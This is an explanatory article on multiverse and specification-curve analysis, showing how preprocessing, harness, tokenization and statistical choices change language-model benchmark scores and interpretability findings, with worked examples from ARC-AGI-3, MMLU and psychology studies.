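# Multiverse analysis of preprocessing choices in language-model evaluation and interpretability

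## From text to conclusion: where the choices enter

Multiverse analysis tests how much a research result depends on the researcher's choices. The researcher runs every defensible version of an analysis, rather than the usual one, and reports all the results. The method comes from psychology, but it applies equally well to measurements of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Measuring such a model requires preprocessing choices: how to lay out a question, how to split it into units, which number format to compute in and how much text to allow. Developers cite the resulting measurements when they argue that a model is safe to release, so it matters whether equally reasonable choices would have led to a different answer.

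In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one test setup and 70.3% in another (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The two setups differed in the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that sets which tools the model can reach, what carries over between requests and how it manages the accumulated text.

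ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had explained the two harnesses in September, when it tested the previous version of the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarizes old text instead of cutting it off. The harness therefore changes what information the model has at each move. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses, at six settings of reasoning effort (roughly, how much reasoning the model does before it acts).

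| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These choices produce twelve scores for one model on one set of games, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. The two choices also interact. Reasoning effort changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by about 3 in the Provider Adapter, so an analyst who varied effort only in the Provider Adapter would conclude that it hardly matters.

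Even the ranking of models depends on the harness. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores appear to come from adapter runs, since those for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores Faisal gives.

There is a decent case for each setup. OpenAI had made the case for the second in July 2026, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to the harness discarding the model's reasoning after every action and to the lack of compaction. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that a standardized setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. It has since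 decided to publish both scores, on the ground that one shows how models compare through the same minimal interface and the other shows how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. Somebody worried about what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in the hands of a capable user should probably look at the adapter score, because customers can switch those features on. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness where the model could write and run its own code. It treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and as a departure from the conditions of its human testing, since the human participants had no code interpreter. Deciding when a change of setup changes what is being measured is itself a matter of judgment.

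### One safety question, step by step

Few preprocessing choices are publicly disputed. Most are made in default settings and configuration files, and the easiest way to find them is to follow one question through the whole process. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, and whether it internally distinguishes them from harmless ones.

The analyst starts with raw text, say 1,000 requests for help with dangerous things. Someone has to decide what counts as dangerous and whether to include borderline cases. The analyst then chooses a prompt format, which is the wording, separators, spacing and layout around each request. The request can stand alone, or follow a label such as "Question:" or a general instruction to be helpful and safe. Developers train chat models on conversations with fixed markers around each speaker's turn, a pattern called the chat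 template. Most analysts apply the template, but some leave it out, for instance to compare a chat model with its base model, which was not trained on the markers.

A model takes numbers as input, so a program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The tokenizer cuts any given text in one default way, called the canonical tokenization, though other cuts would spell out the same characters. The analyst can change the tokens by accident, since a stray space at the end of a prompt is invisible on the screen but may change the last token.

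Inputs to many models should also start with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Some software adds it automatically, and some leaves it to the user. If the chat template contains one and the tokenizer adds another, the model receives two, usually without any warning. The analyst also sets a maximum length, and the software drops any excess from the beginning or the end.

The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. For each token, the model calculates how much weight to give every token up to that point, then mixes in information from them in that proportion. This is how the vector for the word "it" can gain information about what "it" refers to. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations.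 After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

All of this arithmetic involves rounding, and the amount depends on the precision, which is the number format the model computes in. A 32-bit format keeps more digits than a 16-bit one but takes more memory and time. Analysts with limited hardware often use quantization, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in even fewer bits. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

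### Scoring the answer

From here the analysis can go two ways. An analyst studying behavior collects the model's answers, and has to choose how the software picks tokens (always the most probable one, or a random draw according to the probabilities) and how long an answer may run. The analyst also has to choose how to identify refusals. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" takes little compute, but it misses refusals that are worded differently and counts answers that open with an apology and then supply the recipe anyway. Many evaluators therefore use a judge, a second language model that reads each answer and scores it. A judge is more flexible, but it needs its own prompt, template, precision and length limit, so every choice described so far has to be made again.

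The last step is to summarize the scores. The analyst may average over all requests, or first within each type of harm and then across types, which gives rare types more weight. Some answers will be empty or garbled, and dropping them gives a different refusal rate than counting them as non-refusals. The conclusion is often a yes or a no, such as "the model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests", so a change of one percentage point can reverse it when the rate is near the threshold.

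### Looking inside the model

The other route from text to conclusion goes through the model's activations, which interpretability researchers study to learn what the model represents and how it arrives at its output. A safety case may one day depend on their findings, because a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently elsewhere.

The simplest interpretability tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. For example, an analyst might record activations for harmful and harmless requests and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe does well on new requests, the information is present in the activations, although this alone does not establish that the model uses it. The analyst has to choose which layer to read and whether to use a single position, such as the last token of the request, or an average over all tokens. With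 an average, it also matters whether the BOS token is included.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. Researchers often compute one for refusal by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If adding this vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction has some causal effect on refusal. The researcher chooses how strongly to add the vector and where.

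The individual numbers in a model's activations rarely correspond to anything a person could name, because the model spreads many concepts over the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on mentions of weapons and another on polite phrasing. The features depend on the size of the dictionary and on the text used to produce the activations, and preparing that text involves the same formatting and tokenization choices as the rest of the analysis.

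A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular behavior. The usual evidence is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value and observes how the output changes. If refusals disappear, the component seems to matter for refusing. The replacement could be zero, the component's average value, or its value on another input, and each removes slightly different information.

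A specification is one complete set of choices, from the raw text to the result. Ten choices with two defensible options each give 1,024 specifications, and ten with three options each give 59,049. A typical paper reports one specification or a handful.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Psychologists faced this problem before language-model researchers did. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a researcher can still make while collecting and analyzing data, such as which participants to exclude or which outcome to report. A researcher who makes liberal use of this freedom can easily find an effect where none exists. When there is no real difference, a standard significance test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Someone who tries five independent analyses and reports the best has a chance of 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>,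 or about 23%. Analyses of the same data are correlated, so the actual chance is normally lower than 23%, but still above 5%.

This is sometimes cheating. But a researcher who runs just one analysis, in good faith, can still get a misleading result if different data would have led them to run a different one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the "garden of forking paths", a phrase from a story by Jorge Luis Borges.

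Suppose an analyst expects a new model to refuse more harmful requests than the old one, but the first run shows no improvement. The analyst reads the answers and finds that a 200-token limit cut many of them off before the refusal. Raising the limit is the right correction, and the improvement then appears. But if the first run had shown the expected improvement, the analyst would probably never have read the answers, and would have missed any flaw that favored the new model. When analysts check unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, their results drift over many such decisions toward what they expected.

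One remedy is to fix every choice in writing before looking at any data. This prevents forking paths, but another analyst who was equally careful and also committed to a plan might have chosen a different template.

### Sampling error and specification error

Suppose the analyst finds that the model refused 900 of the 1,000 requests. This number is subject to sampling error, since it would have been slightly different with other requests of the same kind, or in a second run on the same requests if the software draws tokens at random. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent requests, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here about 0.95 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 88.1% to 91.9%.

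A colleague runs the same 1,000 requests through the same model with a different but equally reasonable prompt format and finds 820 refusals. The colleague's interval is 79.6% to 84.4%, which does not overlap the first. Suppose both people had the software pick the most probable token every time. Then neither the choice of requests nor random token sampling can explain the gap. The results differ because the two people set up the measurement differently, which is called specification error.

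Both analysts calculated the interval correctly. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions, where each repetition draws new requests and keeps everything else fixed. The true value here is the refusal rate that the analyst would find with unlimited requests in that prompt format, with that tokenizer, at that precision. The formula includes *p* and *n* but does not account for the choice of format.

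It helps to write the result of a specification *s* as a sum:

result = *μ* + *δ<sub>s</sub>* + *ε*

Here *μ* is the average over all defensible specifications, *δ<sub>s</sub>* is the amount by which this specification departs from that average, and *ε* is sampling error. Suppose the departures have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation for 1,000 requests is √(4² + 0.95²), or 4.11 points. With 10,000 requests it is 4.01. Using ten times as many requests cuts the confidence interval to less than a third of its width but barely reduces the total uncertainty. Similarly, more games in ARC-AGI-3 would give more precise estimates of GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score and its 98.6% score at maximum effort, but the 36-point gap between them would most likely remain.

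The 4 points are invented for this example. Sampling error has a formula because the analyst can treat the requests as random draws from a larger pool, but prompt formats are not drawn that way. How much the results vary across specifications depends on which specifications someone considers defensible. A single run, however large, contains no information about that variation, so the analyst has to run the other specifications to measure it.

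## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work

Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced multiverse analysis under that name in 2016 and demonstrated it on a psychology study of fertility and religion. In that 2013 study, Kristina Durante, Ashley Rae and Vladas Griskevicius asked 275 women about their religiosity, menstrual cycle and relationship status. Single women at a fertile point in their cycle reported less religiosity than other single women, while women in committed relationships reported more religiosity at a fertile point. A test of this interaction gave p = .012, which means that a pattern at least this strong would appear in about 1.2% of samples if fertility and relationship status did not interact. A second study, with 502 women, gave p = .004. In that study, the interaction also appeared for social attitudes and for the choice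 between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, in both voting and campaign donations.

Durante and her colleagues had to use the questionnaire answers to classify women as high or low fertility and as single or committed. They estimated when each woman's next period would start, counted back to find her current cycle day, and put women on days 7–14 in the high-fertility group and those on days 17–25 in the low-fertility group. They excluded everyone else from the analysis. Steegen and her colleagues looked for other defensible ways to classify the women, and found many of them in Durante's own publications.

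| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which cycle days count as high and low fertility | 5, for example days 7–14 against 17–25, or days 9–17 against all other days |
| How to estimate the start of the next period | 2 in the first study, 3 in the second |
| Who counts as single | 3, depending on what to do with women who are "dating or involved with only one partner" |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles | 3: keep them, or exclude them by calculated or by self-reported cycle length |
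| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

The first study's options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty are inconsistent because they use one measure of cycle length to date the next period and the other to exclude women, so 120 data sets remain. The second study has 210 data sets.

Steegen and her colleagues then ran the original test on every data set. In the first study, only 7 of the 120 data sets gave a p-value below .05, including the published result (p = .012). The other p-values were spread fairly evenly from .05 to 1. In the second study, 88 of the 210 data sets (42%) gave a significant interaction for religiosity, compared with 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting and 57% for donations.

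When about half the results are significant, it helps to see which choices produced them. Steegen and her colleagues printed the p-values in a grid, with a row or column for each option. For social attitudes, significance depended almost entirely on how they classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". Counting them as single nearly always produced a significant interaction, and counting them as committed never did. The choice arose because this answer on the questionnaire was ambiguous. A clearer answer would have removed the choice and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 data sets. Voting and donations showed no such pattern, and every choice could change whether the result was significant.

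None of this proves that fertility has no effect on religiosity. A p-value above .05 may only mean that the sample was too small, and some of the options exclude much of the sample. Steegen and her colleagues concluded that the first study's result was too fragile to take seriously and that readers should reserve judgment on most of the others. They considered only options that Durante's team might realistically have chosen, which suits a critique of one published study. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman distinguish this use from the two more ambitious uses of persuading skeptics that a result is solid and working out the right answer when nobody knows how best to analyze the data. Most disputes about the method concern the last use.

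### Drawing the curve

Steegen and her colleagues varied only the data preparation and kept the statistical test fixed. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, also varied the statistical model and proposed a three-step procedure in which the researcher lists the reasonable specifications, plots all their results, and tests them jointly.

A specification belongs on the list if it fits the theory, if the researcher expects it to be statistically valid, and if it does not duplicate another. For example, an analyst who already takes the logarithm of *x* + 1 gains nothing by adding a version with *x* + 1.1. If the list is too long to run in full, a random sample of a few thousand specifications is enough.

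*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) uses as its main example a 2014 paper by Kiju Jung and colleagues, who reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously and prepare less. Jung's team left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, as outliers, rated the femininity of each name on an 11-point scale, and tested whether femininity mattered more for storms that did more damage. The alternatives in *Specification curve analysis* include six ways to handle outliers, a simple male/female coding of the names, a second regression model, and the logarithm of damage in place of dollars, for a total of 1,728 specifications. A supplement to the paper defends each alternative.

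A specification curve has two stacked panels that share a horizontal axis. Each position on the axis is one specification, ordered from the lowest estimate on the left to the highest on the right. The upper panel shows each estimate as a dot. The estimates must be in the same unit to be comparable, so Simonsohn and his colleagues converted every result into the number of extra deaths from a feminine name. Their estimates ranged from −1 to +12. All but 24 were above zero, though only 37 were statistically significant.

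The lower panel has a row for every option, such as "exclude two storms" or "control for year", with a mark under each specification that used it. An option whose marks are spread evenly makes little difference on average, while one whose marks bunch up at one end tends to go with high or low estimates. In the hurricane data, about half of the specifications with the lowest estimates had no control for year, compared with about a fifth of those near the median. Specifications without that control were also common at the top of the range, so leaving it out made the results more extreme in both directions. Reading one row at a time can miss the effect of combinations. Estimates were negative only when the specification combined several options, including the logarithm of damage, no control for year, and ordinary linear regression.

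The curve was useful in the dispute over the hurricane paper. After the paper appeared, the journal published letters from four groups of critics, who each argued for a different specification in which the effect vanished. Two groups objected that the data still included storms with more than 100 deaths. A third wanted to add an interaction between damage and the storm's intensity, and the fourth wanted to leave damage out. Simonsohn and colleagues found that readers did not have to settle these disagreements, because even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect nonsignificant. The effect was nonsignificant in nearly 1,700 of their specifications and significant in 37.

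### Why 80% of specifications is not a p-value

The specifications all analyze the same data, often with only one small difference between them, so a significant effect in 80% of them does not mean the effect is probably real. If the women in the fertile group are a little less religious by chance, that difference will appear in nearly every data set in the multiverse. Similarly, if a thousand prompt formats are tested on the same 1,000 requests, the chance involved in choosing those requests affects all the results.

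A little algebra gives the size of the problem. Suppose each of *S* specifications produces an estimate with sampling variance *σ*², and any two estimates have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*S*)

The average of 1,000 specifications has a thousandth of the variance of a single estimate when *ρ* = 0, but 90% of it when *ρ* = 0.9, so averaging highly correlated specifications reduces sampling error only slightly.

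The share of significant results also depends on how the analyst divides up the options. If four out of five specifications support a claim, the share is 80%. If the analyst then adds ten minor variants of the fifth, which also fail, the share falls to 4 out of 15, or 27%, although nobody has learned anything new. Rohrer and colleagues describe the tendency to read the most frequent result as the most probable one, which data visualization researchers have called the "illusion of probability". Those researchers recommend treating every result from a justified specification as a possibility, however rare it is. Rohrer and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that many readers or authors will avoid reading frequency as probability.

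### Testing the whole curve

Simonsohn and his colleagues test whether a curve as a whole is compatible with no effect. The specifications are correlated in complicated ways, so no simple formula works. Instead, they create data with no effect and see what curves result.

For an experiment, or anything that resembles one, the test works as follows:

1. Run all the specifications on the real data and reduce the curve to a single number, such as the median estimate.
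2. Shuffle the column that holds the supposed cause. In the hurricane data, each storm keeps its deaths, damage, year and wind speed but receives another storm's name. Any remaining link between names and deaths is a coincidence.
3. Run all the specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same number.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times (they did it 500 times). The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets whose number is at least as extreme as the real one, with exact ties counting half.

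Because every shuffled data set goes through all the specifications, the correlations between specifications are the same as in the real analysis. An analyst comparing two chat models on the same requests could similarly swap the models' labels on a random half of the requests, making the same swaps in every specification.

The only assumption is that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that any storm could have received any name. This is a little doubtful for hurricanes, because Atlantic storms received only women's names from 1953 to 1978.

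In observational data, shuffling would also destroy the links between the supposed cause and the control variables. The 2020 version therefore removes the estimated effect from the outcome instead. specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to a software package for the method, sets out the calculation. If specification *k* estimates that each unit of *x* raises the outcome *y* by *b<sub>k</sub>*, the analyst replaces the outcome with

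*y*\*<sub>k</sub> = *y* − *b<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub>*

The same regression on this new outcome gives an effect of exactly zero. The analyst then randomly draws as many rows as the data set has, with replacement, and refits every specification on its own adjusted outcome. All the specifications must use the same rows in each draw, again to preserve their correlation. About a thousand draws give the range of curves to expect if no specification had a real effect.

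The 2015 version used three summary numbers: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the predicted sign, and the share that were also significant. Besides the hurricane-name finding, Simonsohn and his colleagues tested two findings from a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent fictitious résumés to real employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks and seemed to gain less from a better résumé. Two regression models, three samples (men, women or both) and fifteen measures of résumé quality gave 90 specifications.

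| Finding | Median estimate | Predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names, more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = .459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = .156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = .850) |
| Black names, fewer calls back | 3.1 points fewer (p < .002) | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 85 of 90 (p < .002) |
| Black names, less benefit from a better résumé | 2.0 points smaller (p = .030) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

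The hurricane finding fails on every measure. The real data produced 37 significant results, but 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets produced at least as many, so 37 is no more than expected by chance. The lower callback rate for Black names is robust, but the finding about résumé quality is weak.

The middle column shows that agreement among specifications can be weaker evidence than it seems. All 90 specifications found that Black names receive fewer calls. Ninety independent coin tosses would almost never all land the same way, but the p-value here is .125. Because ties count half, that means all 90 specifications also agreed in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets, where names had no effect.

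The 2020 version of specification-curve analysis uses Stouffer's Z instead of the share of specifications with the predicted sign. Stouffer's Z is the sum of the specifications' *z*-values (each roughly the estimate divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the number of specifications. If the tests were independent and there were no real effect, 95% of Z values would lie between −1.96 and 1.96. In specr's worked example, which has 24 specifications, the simulated range without an effect was −7.57 to 6.86. In those simulations, the number of significant positive results ranged from 0 to 10, so finding 10 out of 24 would be weak evidence of an effect.

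The joint test also works with some faulty specifications. In the supplement to the 2020 paper, Simonsohn and colleagues simulated count data that violated the assumptions of a standard regression model. Each of five specifications alone gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the joint test did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. When there was a real effect, the joint test detected it more often than any single specification did, especially with Stouffer's Z.

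The null hypothesis is that the effect is zero in every specification. A small p-value is evidence against that, but it does not show that the median is a good estimate of anything or that most of the specifications are right.

### When the specifications answer different questions

The most serious objections to the joint test concern which specifications go into it. In *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, Semken and Rossell (2022) simulated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 observations of a treatment *x*, a control variable *z* and an outcome *y*, where *z* = *x* + noise and *y* = *z* + noise. Once *z* is in the regression, *x* has no effect on *y*. They used two specifications, one with the control and one without. The estimated effect is about 0 with the control and about 1 without it, because *x* then stands in for *z*. The median is therefore about 0.5,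 and the joint test gave a false positive in all 100 data sets. More data would not help, because the median would only get closer to 0.5.

A regression without a necessary control is not statistically valid and does not belong on the list of specifications, but excluding it requires the researcher to know which controls are necessary. Simonsohn and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the method is for arbitrary decisions about how to measure things, and that disagreements over control variables tend to be more conceptual.

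The example shows how hard that can be. Suppose *x* is the length of a training course, *z* is skill and *y* is wages. If longer courses make people more skilled, and skill raises wages, then the course has a total effect of 1 and the regression without the control is correct. If people who are already skilled choose longer courses, the course has no effect and the regression with the control is correct. A median of 0.5 is wrong in either case. Both explanations can produce exactly the same data, so choosing between them requires knowledge about courses.

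Semken and Rossell's second objection is that opposite effects can cancel when averaged. Their real example is a 2019 paper by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who ran specification curves on large surveys of teenagers and concluded that digital technology had about as negative an association with well-being as regularly eating potatoes. Semken and Rossell separated the technologies and the outcomes. In American data on some 75,000 students, those who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day had 1.88 times the odds of reporting suicidal thoughts that non-users had. Heavy television viewing showed no such increase. In British data, heavy users of social media had 2.72 times the odds of self-reported depressive symptoms, but their parents reported *fewer* difficulties than the parents of non-users. Associations like these average out to near zero, which describes them poorly. Semken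 and Rossell stress that they are only associations, and unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more.

Their alternative is to estimate each pair of technology and outcome separately, and to weight the specifications by how well the data support them. The weight of specification *s* is approximately

*e*<sup>−EBIC<sub>s</sub>/2</sup> / Σ<sub>s′</sub> *e*<sup>−EBIC<sub>s′</sub>/2</sup>

where EBIC is a score that is lower for models that fit well and higher for models with many variables. In the simulation, nearly all the weight goes to the regression that includes *z*, and the false positives disappear. This is a real improvement when the only question is which variables help to predict the outcome. It does not solve the problem of the training course, because skill predicts wages in both stories and the method would control for it in both. Nor does model fit offer much help with choices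 such as prompt format, where the options are different ways of taking a measurement rather than rival models of the same data.

### Equivalent, not equivalent, or uncertain

Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad proposed in 2021 that researchers sort their decisions into three types before combining them in a multiverse. As Rohrer and colleagues summarize the scheme, the options in a Type E decision are equivalent in principle, so the choice between them is arbitrary. In a Type N decision the options are not equivalent, because one may measure the concept better, estimate a different effect, or give a more precise answer. In a Type U decision the researcher does not know whether the options are equivalent. Only Type E decisions belong together in one multiverse. When researchers are unsure which control variables to include, Del Giudice and Gangestad advise them to run a separate multiverse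 for each possibility.

They worry that a few decisions wrongly treated as arbitrary can quickly enlarge the multiverse and hide a real effect, "drowning reasonable effect estimates in a sea of unjustified alternatives", in a passage that the developers of the specr package quote. For example, suppose ten good specifications all find an effect, and an analyst adds three decisions with two options each, where one of the two is always a mistake. Only ten of the resulting 80 specifications are free of mistakes. If the mistakes hide the effect, seven-eighths of the curve will show no effect, and a reader may conclude that the finding was fragile. For this reason, the specr developers delayed offering the joint test for some time. They eventually added it because so many users asked for it, but they remained concerned about misuse.

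Rohrer and colleagues find the distinctions sensible in theory but hard to apply. Social scientists are often unsure how their variables affect one another, so Type U decisions may be the usual case. Running a separate multiverse for each one makes more work for authors and readers. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, similarly describe researchers' choices as often defensible but rarely based on strong theory. Researchers may also decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their claim. Choosing the list of options in advance prevents this, but researchers can still disagree about what belongs on it. For example, Jean Twenge and colleagues did not accept Orben and Przybylski's list, ran their own specification curve on the same surveys, and found a substantial negative association between social media and well-being among girls.

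Simonsohn and his colleagues consider it neither possible nor desirable to remove this kind of judgment, since only someone who knows the subject can say which analyses make sense. The curve can, however, separate two sorts of disagreement. If both sides accept roughly the same specifications but had reported different ones, the full curve should resolve the disagreement. If they accept different specifications, as in the dispute over teenagers, they need to argue about theory. Another response is to collect the options from many researchers. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) describes a procedure for doing this, with a worked example from a large project on how people process words in different languages. A large group can catch options that one team would overlook, but its members can also be collectively unsure whether those options are equivalent.

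Studies with many analysts provide some evidence on how much of the disagreement comes from unclear questions. In a project published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Rohrer and colleagues report that a later reanalysis greatly reduced the variation by keeping only the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. In 2025 Katrin Auspurg criticized a large multiverse study by Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas on similar grounds. Once she had clearly defined what the models should estimate, many of them were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation in results.

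These reanalyses are a good reason to define the question before counting specifications, but the original variation is still important. All 29 teams believed they were answering the question they were given, and a reader of only one team's report could not have known that another team had understood it differently. Differences in how people interpret the question therefore matter when the aim is to find out how much published conclusions depend on who did the analysis.

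### How many choices have to change

The median, the share of significant results and the flip rate (the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different conclusions) all describe the whole set of specifications. A reader of a single paper may be more interested in how close its analysis is to one that would not support the claim. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Minimum Specification Perturbation*, measure this distance as the fewest choices that must change, with the data held fixed, before the claim loses support.

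Let the baseline be the specification that the researchers reported, and let *c*(*s*) be the number of choices on which specification *s* differs from it. Suppose the claim is that an effect is positive. The claim loses support under *s* if the confidence interval contains zero or lies entirely below it. The minimum specification perturbation (MSP) is the smallest *c*(*s*) among the specifications under which the claim loses support. If there are no such specifications, the MSP is infinite.

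Dang and colleagues' toy example has two choices with two options each. The baseline interval is [100, 600]. Changing the estimator gives [80, 500], so the claim still holds. Changing the control variables gives [−40, 200], which contains zero, so the MSP is 1. Changing both gives [−300, −30], a significant effect in the opposite direction. They report the distance to a reversal separately (here it is 2), because an estimate can jump from clearly positive to clearly negative without any interval containing zero. In one of their simulations with a weak effect, this happened in 81.5% of runs.

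The fertility study is a good test because Steegen and her colleagues printed all the p-values. The published result for religiosity in the second study was p = .004. Comparing days 9–17 with all other days, instead of using the original fertility groups, raises the p-value to about .08 with nothing else changed, so the MSP is 1. Durante herself defined the fertility groups differently in another paper.

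Changing a single analysis choice can overturn a claim even when most specifications support it. Dang and colleagues reanalyzed a classic data set on the earnings of people in an American job-training program. With survey respondents as the comparison group, their baseline suggested that training lowered earnings by $3,807. Eight of the twelve specifications supported a negative effect, but adding more control variables changed the estimate to a gain of $879, with an interval that contained zero. The baseline was probably wrong, because when Dang and colleagues used the program's randomized control group instead, their main estimate was a gain of $1,610. The MSP identifies a choice that matters, but not which option is better.

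It can also lead the analyst to choices that nobody had listed. In the randomized data, switching to matching, which compares each trainee with the most similar person in the control group, cut the estimated gain to $374 and made it nonsignificant. Dang and colleagues traced this to the software's default setting for ties rather than to matching itself. For 108 of the 185 trainees, several people in the control group were equally similar, and the program took whichever came first. As a result, five people carried 46% of the weight in the control group. When the analysts divided the weight equally among the tied candidates, the estimate rose to $1,785 and was significant again.

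Adding options to the list can shorten the distance but never lengthen it. When Dang and colleagues expanded the twelve job-training specifications to 54, the distance to a significant reversal fell from three choices to one. An MSP of 1 therefore stands however many options another analyst adds, while a larger value holds only for the list that produced it. Sampling error also tends to lower the MSP, because the more specifications there are close to the baseline, the more likely it is that one of their intervals will include zero by chance. Dang and colleagues therefore treat a small MSP as a warning, not proof that the claim is fragile. Del Giudice and Gangestad's objection applies to the MSP as much as to the median. Moving a median takes many bad specifications, but a single unjustified option next to the baseline can reduce the MSP to 1.

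## Tokenization

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single bytes, which in plain English text are single characters. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a large body of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats.

Suppose the text consists of "_cat" ten times, "_hat" six times and "_can" five times, where "_" stands for a space. The most frequent pair is "a" and "t", with 16 occurrences, so "at" becomes a new token. The next merges produce "_c", with 15 occurrences, and then "_cat", with ten. A real tokenizer performs tens of thousands of merges.

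To encode a text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It turns " cat" into _ | c | at, then _c | at, and finally _cat, which is the canonical tokenization. But the smaller pieces are still in the vocabulary, so four other sequences spell " cat": _c | at, _c | a | t, _ | c | at, and _ | c | a | t. A model can process any of these non-canonical tokenizations, although its training text contained almost none of them.

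The number of possible tokenizations multiplies with each added word, so ten words with five tokenizations each can be tokenized in nearly ten million ways. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, report an average of about 10<sup>72</sup> tokenizations per Tamil sentence with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3. The average is only about 10<sup>10</sup> with the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3, because it already splits Tamil almost into single characters.

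### The space before the answer

Analysts rarely choose a non-canonical tokenization on purpose, but they can easily end up with one in a multiple-choice test. The prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and the software checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token. In normal text a space follows the colon. The analyst can put that space at the end of the prompt and score the token "D", or end the prompt at the colon and score the token "_D", where the underscore stands for the space. Both conventions are common in published studies, and even widely used evaluation software is inconsistent.

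*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on 15 models with MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions from 57 fields. Besides accuracy, it reports calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The measure is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts the answers into ten bins by the probability the model gave them, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Four of the models show the range of results (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

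| Model | Accuracy, separate space | Accuracy, joined space | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

Joining the space to the letter raised accuracy for all 15 models, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. It reduced calibration error for 12. It also changed the top-ranked model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. The largest gain in the study was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on one of five other datasets. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the gain shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

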